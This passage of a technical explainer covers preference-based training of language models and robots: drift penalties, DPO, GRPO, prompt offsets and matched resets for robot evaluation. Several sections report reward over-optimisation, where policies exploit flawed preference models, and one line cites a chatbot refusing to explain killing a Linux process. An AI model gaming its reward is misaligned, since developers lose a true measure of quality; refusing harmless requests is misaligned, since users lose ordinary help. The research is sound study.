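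This pattern did not appear in the team's smaller test environments, so it isn't general. One of those environments, a small grid with two rooms, showed another cause of failure. The agent earned a reward for staying in the inner room, and the original agents rarely left it. Because there were few clips of the outer room, a single preference model sometimes scored places there higher than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse because they went to the outer room to collect that false reward.

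An ensemble of five preference models fixed this. Each model gave different arbitrary scores to the unfamiliar room, so averaging them lowered the false peaks, and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about equally well with and without the ensemble, so testing only them would not have revealed its benefit. McKinney and colleagues caution that a fix that works on a tiny grid may not work on larger tasks.

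### A penalty for drifting away

Researchers working with text often add a different safeguard. They start from a policy that already writes reasonably well and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with this reward:

```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) - β × ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )
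```

Here *x* is the post, *y* is the summary and *r* is the preference model's score. π(*y*|*x*) and π0(*y*|*x*) are the probabilities of the summary under the policy being trained and the starting policy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a summary has become ten times as likely as at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23.

The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the new policy's outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the outputs close to those the preference model saw in training. It also discourages the policy from giving nearly the same high-scoring answer every time.

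Stiennon and colleagues then weakened the penalty to see how far they could optimise against an early version of their preference model. People compared the resulting summaries with ones the posts' authors had written. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred them less often than the model predicted, and the gap grew until the summaries with higher predicted preference were the ones people preferred less often.

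Human judgements are too expensive to trace this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large fixed preference model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller preference models to 90% of those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models without a drift penalty and measured the true score along the way. For reinforcement learning, this formula described the results well, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

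```
true score = d × (α - b × ln d)
```

The constants α and *b* depend on such things as the size of the preference model and the amount of data. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The true score peaks when ln *d* equals α/*b* − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
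| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit comes early. By the last row, the policy is no better than it was at the start, yet the learned score has kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*. Larger preference models and more comparisons led to higher true scores, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

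When Gao and colleagues added the penalty back, it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, though the learned score was higher with it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Still, it suggests that the penalty limits how far an agent can exploit a bad reward but does not improve the reward itself. KL divergence is only a rough measure of risk, since a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

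### How far is too far?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, doubling the comparisons raises the justified KL divergence by only about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2), and drifting further risks over-optimisation.

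In a simplified version of the problem, the agent chooses one of many answers whose true scores follow a normal distribution. Comparisons can only help it choose among the answers they include. The best of *n* such answers beats the average by an amount that grows with the square root of ln *n*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak true scores when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% or 96% when a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. For the smallest preference model with noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted equally well. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy. Given these limits, the rule is a reasonable guide to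 diminishing returns, but it can hardly be relied on to choose a safe setting for a robot.

Ensembles may help with text as well as in small grids. Thomas Coste and colleagues argued this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), though Lambert and Calandra call the remedy partial in *The Alignment Ceiling*. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Lambert and Calandra trace part of the wider problem to a habit from ordinary reinforcement learning, where engineers assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is going up. They give the example of a chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

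### Skipping the separate preference model

In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy learns from comparisons without a separate preference model or a reinforcement-learning loop. The method, known as DPO, starts from the same goal of a high reward with a penalty for drift. For any given reward *r*, a formula gives the policy that achieves this goal exactly:

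```
π(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

The best policy takes the starting policy's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive. But the formula also works in reverse, and gives the reward for which a particular policy would be the best one:

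```
r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β × ln Z(x)
```

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β ln *Z*(*x*), and it cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two policies can supply. If *w* is the answer that the rater preferred and *l* is the other one, the loss for the pair is:

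```
loss = - ln σ( β × ln( π(w|x) / π0(w|x) )
             - β × ln( π(l|x) / π0(l|x) ) )
```

Here σ is the logistic function. The loss is the same one that fits a preference model, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the scores. Training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with larger corrections for pairs the policy currently gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without that weighting, the language model degenerated.

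A predicted preference of 0.77 corresponds to a score gap of 1.2. With β at 0.1, that gap requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to rise by a factor of exp(12), or about 160,000. Small changes to the probabilities of many words can produce a factor this large, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard reinforcement learning, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and single replies. It was much simpler to run because it didn't need to generate new text during training.

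DPO still needs people's comparisons and an assumption about how people make them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it also needs a starting policy, which it now uses to apply the drift penalty. Ideally, both answers in each pair come from that policy. When the policy isn't available, as with many public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred answers.

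Removing the preference model doesn't remove over-optimisation. Rafailov and other colleagues studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for human judgement. The formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted the rise and fall of quality in these methods. Correcting for answer length, a feature such models easily exploit, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so new exploits are not marked down unless someone collects new pairs.

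For a robot, the hardest requirement to meet is that both attempts share a prompt. The equivalent of *x* is the state from which an attempt begins. If one attempt starts with a full table and the other with a nearly empty one, their values of *Z* differ and no longer cancel, which leaves a difference in the loss that is hard to compute.

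## Why the method suits text

Two answers from a language model can always start from the same state, because the model's state while writing is just the prompt plus the text so far. A program can restore any earlier state, even one partway through an answer, by feeding the same text in again. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that few reinforcement-learning environments allow a return to an intermediate state. Gym, a widely used toolkit for building them, only supports a return to the initial state.

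The reset also takes little time, and nobody has to put physical objects back in place. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite speeds of up to 5,000 tokens a second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. At that speed, nine summaries of 48 tokens each would take about a tenth of a second. Any two of them form a matched pair, since they respond to the same post and differ only because the model picks its tokens partly at random. This applies to single answers. Once a user has replied, or a program has clicked a button on a live website, feeding the text in again no longer restores everything that matters.

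### From prompts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, from GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages and often didn't do what users asked. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and 40 contractors wrote others and acted as raters.

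The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a preference model learned from the rankings. The policy then trained on 31,000 prompts that had no human answers or judgements, with the preference model's score as its reward.

Each ranking covered four to nine answers. A ranking implies a preference within every pair of answers, so *K* answers give *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

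These are not 36 independent judgements, though. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18 bits, half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that scattering the pairs through the training data makes the preference model overfit, because pairs from one prompt have so much in common. The usual remedy is to process all of a prompt's pairs together and average their losses:

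```
loss for one prompt = - (1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of
                      ln σ( r(x, preferred) - r(x, rejected) )
```

Without the division, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

The preference model scores only finished answers, so the learning algorithm has to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a separate value network to predict the final score from a partial answer, and it credits words that raise the prediction.

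About 85% of the time, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences. These figures reflect training on both human-written answers and rankings, so they don't show how much the rankings contributed.

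Stiennon and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their earlier work on summarisation, collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. When a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on comparisons, raters preferred its summaries to the posts' original ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the original summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage arose because the comparison-trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 percentage points.

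Giving both responses the same prompt removes differences in the starting point, but raters still disagree because people weigh brevity against detail differently. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

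### What cancels when the prompt is shared

Comparisons cannot fix the overall level of the scores. When every comparison stays within one prompt, they also leave a separate level undetermined for each prompt. Write the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* as a part that depends on the answer plus an offset *b*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt:

```
s(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

s(x, y1) - s(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + b(x) - r(x, y2) - b(x)
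                    = r(x, y1) - r(x, y2)
```

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so any choice of *b* fits the raters' answers equally well.

The offset doesn't affect which policy is best, either. The aim of training is a high average score:

```
average of s = average of r over prompts and answers
             + average of b over prompts
```

The policy determines the answers but not the prompts, so it can't change the last term. This still holds if we add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, because the penalty doesn't involve *b*.

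Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that the offset also drops out of the learning step. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy. For one prompt, it adds up each answer's score times the change in that answer's probability, written ∇π. The probabilities of all the answers must still add up to 1, so these changes add up to zero. Subtracting the policy's average score from every answer's score therefore leaves the gradient as it was, and the result contains only differences:

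```
gradient = sum over y1 and y2 of
           [ s(x, y1) - s(x, y2) ] × π(y2|x) × ∇π(y1|x)
```

That is the exact gradient. Computing it would require every possible answer, so in practice an algorithm estimates it from a few samples, and the offset can then do harm. Suppose a prompt's answers score 101 and 102. PPO treats both as excellent until its value network learns that 101.5 is ordinary for this prompt. Wu and colleagues point out that PPO can therefore produce different policies from two preference models that contain identical information about people's preferences. Their algorithm samples two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between the scores. In their tests, it achieved higher learned reward than PPO for the same amount of drift.

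Scoring a larger group of answers to one prompt against each other extends this idea. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the need for a value network. With four illustrative scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Score | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
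|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.2 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.39 |

Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. Adding 100 to every score would leave the last two columns unchanged. But the division also discards the size of the gaps between scores, so four answers whose scores differed only a hundredth as much would get exactly the same final column, even if those differences were mostly noise in the preference model.

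GRPO scores each prompt's group of answers separately, so it also can't make a policy treat two prompts alike. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) raises this problem for pairs of prompts that should get equivalent answers. The preference model may weight qualities differently under each prompt, and training on the two groups separately can then teach the policy to answer the prompts differently.

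### Comparing scores across prompts

The offset matters when someone pools answers to different prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, for instance to build a training set. If one prompt's answers score 7.0 and 5.8 and another's score 2.0 and 0.8, the top half consists of both answers to the first prompt. Keeping those two may be right, or their higher scores may only reflect the first prompt's offset.

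Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the offset affects this kind of selection. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six reward models select the top 30%. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's average score from a separate set of answers and subtracted it from the model's scores. This kept the order of the answers within each prompt the same, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the model.

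So the offsets contained useful information about which prompts had good answers. This is a little surprising, because three of the six models had learned from preference pairs, which don't determine the offset. It probably happened because a network computes every score from features of the text. A feature that wins comparisons under one prompt, such as clear organisation, raises scores under other prompts too. The network may therefore learn a fairly good offset even though the comparisons don't guarantee one.

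Ratings can supply information that the comparisons leave out. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with or without a target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the target selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model trained without it. But it was slightly less accurate at ordering answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). Common benchmarks for reward models test only that kind of ordering, so they would give a higher score to the model that is worse at selecting data.

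Raters can also compare answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues argue should improve the labels. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters frequently pick the wrong one. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because some prompts get better answers than others. In an example with normally distributed scores, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of the scores raises this to 78%.

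In experiments, preference models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality and mostly disappeared when they were far apart. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the close ones, so the benefit might be common in practice.

But the labels came from an existing reward model, which scored all prompts on one scale. The argument assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the gap between two scores. A person may find it much harder to say whether a good apology letter is better than a fair explanation of compound interest than to choose between two apology letters. DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports this kind of difficulty with open-ended interactions in a simulated house, where two recordings could involve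 different rooms, conversations and tasks. For human raters, same-prompt pairs still look like the safer choice, with ratings added if scores must be comparable across prompts.

### Restarting from the middle of an answer

The methods so far restart only from the prompt. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm that also restarts from partial answers. It cuts off a stored answer at a random point and has the current policy write the rest. The preference model scores the result, and the policy learns from the part it wrote. In the summarisation experiments, people had written the stored answers, so the policy could practise finishing good summaries that it might never have begun itself.

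Chang and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated the new policy's summaries better than human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO and 52.6% for direct preference optimisation. The new policy drifted from the starting policy about as much as PPO did. In a separate test with one training run per setting, the win rate rose unevenly with the share of summaries that began from a restart: 60.7% with none, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% with all. No people judged these summaries, so it is unclear how much human readers would notice the improvement.

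Restarts can also show which part of an answer deserves the credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues studied mathematical problems, where a program can check the final answer. At each step of a solution, their method has the model write several continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. If two of eight continuations from just before a step succeed, and six of eight from just after it do, the step has raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75 and gets a credit of 0.5.

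The same technique let the researchers check PPO's value network, which estimates these chances. The network was barely better than random choice at ranking alternative steps. Replacing its estimates with counts from restarts gave better results than PPO in as little as a third of the time, even though each round of training was usually slower.

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use restarts more selectively. When an attempt fails, the model tries to identify its first mistake. It then returns to just before that step, writes a group of new continuations, and learns from their relative scores. The update excludes the text before the restart because all the continuations share it.

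Their theory shows why the choice of restart point matters. If a better action is available in only a tenth of the states that the policy visits, their bounds imply that an algorithm that could always recognise those states would need about a hundred times fewer samples than one that restarted at random. A real model recognises its mistakes imperfectly, and continuations succeeded nearly twice as often when the text before the restart was free of errors as when it still contained one. Even so, the method did better than GRPO and random restarts across ten reasoning benchmarks, and on programming problems it learned two to three times as fast as either.

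For a robot that has dropped a wine glass, the equivalent would be to put the unbroken glass back in the gripper, as it was just before it slipped. As a substitute on real robots, Chang and colleagues suggest letting the starting policy act for a while and then handing over to the policy in training. That policy then gets practice from the middle of a task, but two such attempts will not begin from exactly the same state.

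### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are still used, but they are now one of several sources of reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* describes reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences as a standard stage of training, and says that most reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. Some of the models in *Poolwise* learned from preference pairs, others from ratings, and one from signs of user satisfaction in real conversations.

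A general-purpose language model can also act as the rater. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate answers for helpfulness. The answers they selected had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the range for the six specialised reward models. On this task, the two models chose about as well without special training as models built for the purpose, though human ratings were the standard for both.

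Training may not need a rater when a program can check the result. Samanta and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and describe such checkable rewards as the current approach to training models on multi-step reasoning. This works for arithmetic or code with tests, but a program can't check which of two condolence letters is kinder.

These papers show which kinds of reward researchers use, but not how much each contributes to a commercial chatbot. The prompt is useful as a reset whatever the mix, because the offset shared by a group of answers to one prompt cancels whether the scores come from a human-preference model, an AI rater or a program that checks arithmetic.

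## What breaks when the environment cannot be reset

A language model can be given the same prompt many times, so raters can compare two responses to it, the policy can practise the same task repeatedly, and developers can test two policies on the same question. A robot needs a reset for each of these uses, but the requirements for the reset differ from one use to another.

A matched pair takes only two attempts, but the second must start in very nearly the same state as the first. Practice takes thousands of attempts, whose starting states can vary and usually should, since a robot that has always found the plates in the same places may fail when someone moves them. To compare two policies fairly, testers must give them equally difficult situations, either by matching every scene or by giving each policy a large enough random sample.

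A setting can therefore lack one kind of reset and still have another. The Atari agents of 2017 could start a new game whenever the last one ended, so they got plenty of practice, but their clips did not form matched pairs. A robot in someone's dining room may have the opposite problem. A patient owner might put the plates back once or twice for a comparison, but not ten thousand times for practice.

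### Why long interactions are hard to match

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind, 2022) argues against matched pairs because starting conditions are hard to control in robotics and long interactions can diverge until nobody can compare them. Raters instead judged moments within a single recording.

The objection about starting conditions concerns cost and precision, so better equipment or more staff can weaken it. The objection about divergence needs some qualification, because raters can still compare two summaries of the same post even though they diverge from the first word. If two robot runs start from the same state, any later difference comes from the agent's actions or from chance, and the comparison should measure the effect of those actions.

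The main difficulty is the length of the runs. Suppose one robot knocks a fork off the table in the first ten seconds and spends the next four minutes looking for it, while another clears the table efficiently but breaks a glass at the end. A rater can choose between them, but the choice covers several minutes of behaviour and doesn't show whether the rater based it on the fork or the glass. A human partner makes the runs diverge further, because the partner's requests depend on what the agent has just done, and by the end the two runs may not involve the same task.

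The Interactive Agents Team worked in a simulator, so they could control the starting conditions for the agent's practice. They recreated the layout of the house from a recorded session and replayed the human's instructions step by step while the agent acted freely. The team acknowledged that the replayed human couldn't answer the agent's questions, and that the agent could practise only the sessions that people had already recorded.

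Wilson and colleagues' 2012 method for learning from comparisons relied on resets, but Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method did without them, for a reason that applies even in a simulator. A robot with many joints has an enormous number of possible positions and velocities. A state picked at random would usually be one the robot could never reach by moving, and good behaviour occupies only a small part of the rest. A program could save states the agent has visited and restart from those, but the 2017 method didn't require it.

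The method worked on the tasks used to test it, even though clips that start from different states are harder to interpret. How well it would work in a real dining room depends on how much the starting states differ and whether better behaviour tends to come with easier starts.

### When an easy start decides the comparison

Suppose run A begins with a nearly clear table, which is worth 2 points, and the robot's behaviour adds 1. Run B begins with a full table, worth 0, and the robot's behaviour adds 2. The robot in run B did better work, but run A ends with the better table. If a rater judges the result, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a very different answer from the one it would give if both runs had started equally:

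```
P(A preferred), judging the result = σ( (2 + 1) - (0 + 2) )
                                   = σ(1)  = 0.73

P(A preferred), from equal starts  = σ( 1 - 2 )
                                   = σ(-1) = 0.27
```

The offsets would cancel if the prompt were shared. Here they are 2 and 0, and their difference of 2 outweighs the difference in behaviour.

Instructions can reduce the problem. A rater who fully followed the 2017 instruction to ignore how the agent got into its situation would prefer A only 27% of the time. But a rater who discounted only half of A's head start would score both sides 2 and choose at random. Raters probably find it easier to ignore an extra life on an Atari screen than a table that started almost clear.

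Collecting more comparisons helps if the starts do not depend on the behaviour. The table below shows how often raters prefer the worse behaviour, A, as its share of easy starts rises, assuming that they judge the result and that each run begins from either the easy start or the hard one.

| Easy starts for behaviour A | Easy starts for behaviour B | Chance that raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
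| 73% | 27% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.73 |

In the first row, raters prefer the better behaviour, B, two times out of three, so a large sample will rank the two correctly. But compared with matched pairs, the fitted gap is about 0.7 instead of 1, and establishing that B is better takes roughly twice as many comparisons.

In the last row, a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. About 73% of comparisons will favour A whether there are 100 or 10,000 of them, but the margin of error shrinks from 4 or 5 percentage points to less than half a point.

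The robot's starting conditions can become correlated with its behaviour in ordinary ways. A developer might record the old policy in a cluttered kitchen and the new one in a tidy laboratory. A person resetting the table might put the glasses slightly closer to the arm each time. If the robot makes two attempts in a row, the first may leave the cloth wet for the second.

The agent's own skill can also create the link. A clip from the middle of a good run is likely to begin with a nearly clear table because the robot has already cleared most of it. That start is partly the agent's achievement, so a preference model can reasonably score nearly clear tables highly. But the model may also reward whatever the robot happened to be doing in those clips. If the robot often hovers beside a nearly clear table, the model may reward hovering too.

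The agent can't choose how a run starts, so an offset that the preference model assigned purely to the start would be as harmless as a prompt's. It does harm when the model wrongly attributes part of the start's value to the behaviour. For example, if slow movements occur mostly in easy scenes, the model may score slowness itself highly, and training may produce a slow robot.

### Putting the scene back

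The simplest way to approximate a matched start is for a person to rebuild the scene. A camera saves an image of the original arrangement, and software can overlay a half-transparent copy on the live view while the person moves each object until the two line up. The earlier SceneReplica benchmark similarly used reference images and calibrated equipment to reconstruct physical scenes, according to *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

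A person can use an image to put visible objects back in place, but only as precisely as the camera and their own accuracy allow. A full bottle may look the same as an empty one, and a greasy plate that will slip may look the same as a dry one. Nguyen and colleagues note that object placement, camera position, lighting and physical properties can differ between tasks that are supposed to be identical. Small random differences make comparisons less consistent, while a systematic difference between first and second attempts can bias them. Choosing at random which policy goes first prevents that systematic difference from consistently favouring one policy.

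Restoring scenes also takes a lot of labour. The study by Nguyen and colleagues lasted 41 days and employed up to 30 full-time operators, who reset the scenes, ran the robots and judged the results. It produced 5,699 matched pairs, or 11,398 attempts, plus roughly 2,460 attempts at predefined tasks. That averages about 11 attempts per operator per day if all 30 worked every day, or about 34 if only ten worked on a typical day.

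The predefined tasks for robot arms typically had time limits of 20 to 90 seconds. Even at 90 seconds each, 34 attempts amount to less than an hour of movement, which suggests that the robot moved for only a small part of the working day. This estimate is rough because the operators had other duties and the totals don't separate resets from travel, repairs or scoring. By contrast, contractors in 2017 gave a similar number of answers for one Atari game in about five hours.

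A machine can do some resets. A spring can close a drawer, and a sloping tray can roll a ball back to its start. These devices can be quick and repeatable, but each takes time to build and suits only a narrow task. Devices this simple cannot refold a used napkin. A second robot or a programmed routine can handle more varied objects, but its errors carry over into the next trial's starting state.

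A simulator is easy to reset, and any number of policies can act from the same saved state at once, so it can supply several comparable attempts where a real robot gets one. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to judge actions proposed by an existing robot policy. When the simulator provides the outcomes of several actions from one observation, one version of the training compares every action that led to success with every action that led to failure. If all the actions have the same outcome, there are no pairs to compare. Across five simulated benchmarks, some of which used other kinds of feedback, the method raised success rates by 1.28 to 2.31 percentage points. These gains don't isolate the benefit of having several attempts from the same state.

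A simulator can start both attempts from exactly the same state, but the comparison can still be wrong about the real robot. Nguyen and colleagues list differences in sensing, calibration, physical dynamics and visual appearance as reasons simulated results may not predict real ones. If a simulated glass has too much friction, a careless grip will look as good as a careful one in every pair. More simulated comparisons won't correct this, because both attempts in each pair use the same wrong friction.

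A learned world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a network trained on recordings to predict what the robot will observe after each action. Resetting means giving the network the same opening images again. This avoids programming every object by hand, but each prediction builds on earlier ones, so small errors can accumulate over a run. The model is also least reliable for events with few recordings, such as wine glasses breaking. A rater comparing two predicted runs may judge the network's mistakes instead of the policy's.

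### Testing policies on real robots

Testers can match the starting conditions within each comparison without using the same scene and task in all of them. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let people at seven academic institutions choose their own scenes and tasks, as long as the two policies in each comparison faced closely matched conditions. All the sites used the same kind of equipment, a single robot arm on a movable table with cameras on its wrist and beside it.

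For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random. The evaluator arranged the objects, wrote an instruction, and ran the policies one after the other without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better run, and explained the choice. The next comparison could take place in a different room with different objects. Resets can therefore be less accurate, because the scene has to stay the same only for the two runs being compared.

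The study included 612 such comparisons between seven policies. To check the ranking from these comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress across all the runs and treated that ranking as the standard. Rankings from the paired tests agreed with it better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation in which each policy had 44 attempts across 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

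That result favours varied scenes over a small, fixed test set, but the check was not entirely independent. The standard for comparison used the same tasks as the paired tests and included their runs, while the conventional evaluation used other tasks. The difference in tasks may therefore explain some of the conventional evaluation's poorer agreement with the standard. The result is stronger evidence that a few paired tests can substitute for an exhaustive test of the same tasks than that the ranking would hold in other homes.

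Evaluators' preferences also contained information that the progress scores missed. The two differed in 11% of comparisons, often because the evaluator preferred one of two runs with equal scores. In one pair, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one succeeded on the first attempt while the other dropped the mouse too early and had to pick it up again. Someone watching two table-clearing robots would probably make the same distinction.

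Nguyen and colleagues extended this kind of testing to 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. They compared eight systems. Five were vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions, and three were general-purpose AI models. Evaluators again didn't know which systems they were watching. Both systems in a pair had the same robot, instruction, objects, initial setup and time limit.

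The statistical model behind their ranking makes it clear why matched tasks matter. Each policy has an ability, written θ, and each task has a difficulty, written β. The chance of success is:

```
P(policy p succeeds on task t) = σ( θ_p - β_t )
```

Suppose policy A has an ability of 1 and policy B has an ability of 0. On a matched task, with the two outcomes independent, the formula gives these probabilities:

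| Task difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 3 (hard) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

When exactly one policy succeeds, it is A about 73% of the time, however hard the task is. The difficulty cancels because both policies face the same task, just as a shared prompt's offset does. If A attempted the hard task and B attempted the easy one, only B would succeed 84% of the time.

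Matching doesn't make every task equally useful. On the medium task, just over half of all pairs have a single winner. On the easy task, only about 6% of pairs do, because both policies nearly always succeed. In practice, systems almost always failed at hard tasks. They succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated 9 or 10 for difficulty, compared with 30.7% at those rated 1 to 4. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also recorded partial progress, which can distinguish between two failed attempts.

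The cancellation also works only if a single ability score can describe each policy. If one policy is better with cloth and another with cups, their ranking depends on how often the evaluators happen to choose cloth tasks, even when every start is perfectly matched. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats such effects as noise. Atreya and colleagues use a model that allows for policies doing unusually well or badly on certain groups of tasks, and it infers those groups from the preferences. In their data, this model ranked the policies more accurately than plain Bradley-Terry.

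Stable rankings needed many more comparisons in the larger study. When Nguyen and colleagues drew random samples from their data, about 1,120 comparisons were enough to order 90% of system pairs the same way as the full data. Reaching 95% took about 4,755. Focusing comparisons on the most uncertain pairs cut the number needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500. These figures measure agreement with the study's own final ranking, so they can't show whether that ranking is correct.

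A stricter check split the sites into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. For the single research-grade arm and the two-armed robot, about 85% of pairs of systems were ranked in the same order in both groups. For a cheaper arm, 59% were, compared with 50% for random rankings. Matching the starting conditions within each pair of trials removes the difference between the two starts, but it doesn't ensure that a ranking from one set of homes and offices will hold in another.

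Both studies used comparisons to rank finished policies, not to train them. Training by the standard method would require new pairs as the policy changed, and matching those pairs would mean restoring the scene for each one. Collecting thousands of comparisons may be practical for a shared public ranking but far too much work for every new household task.

### Practising without resets

Reinforcement learning needs many practice attempts, which is a separate problem from getting matched pairs. If a robot makes 10,000 attempts and a person spends one minute restoring the table after each, the resets alone take about 167 hours. The person has to be there for each reset, even though the table doesn't need to match the previous start exactly.

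One common solution is to have the robot undo its own work. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a forward policy that learns to complete the task and a backward policy that learns to return to the start. The table-clearing robot would put the plates in the sink, then take them out and lay the table again. A single network can learn both policies if it receives the desired end state as an input. Other methods treat the problem as several tasks, so that finishing one can leave the robot ready to practise another.

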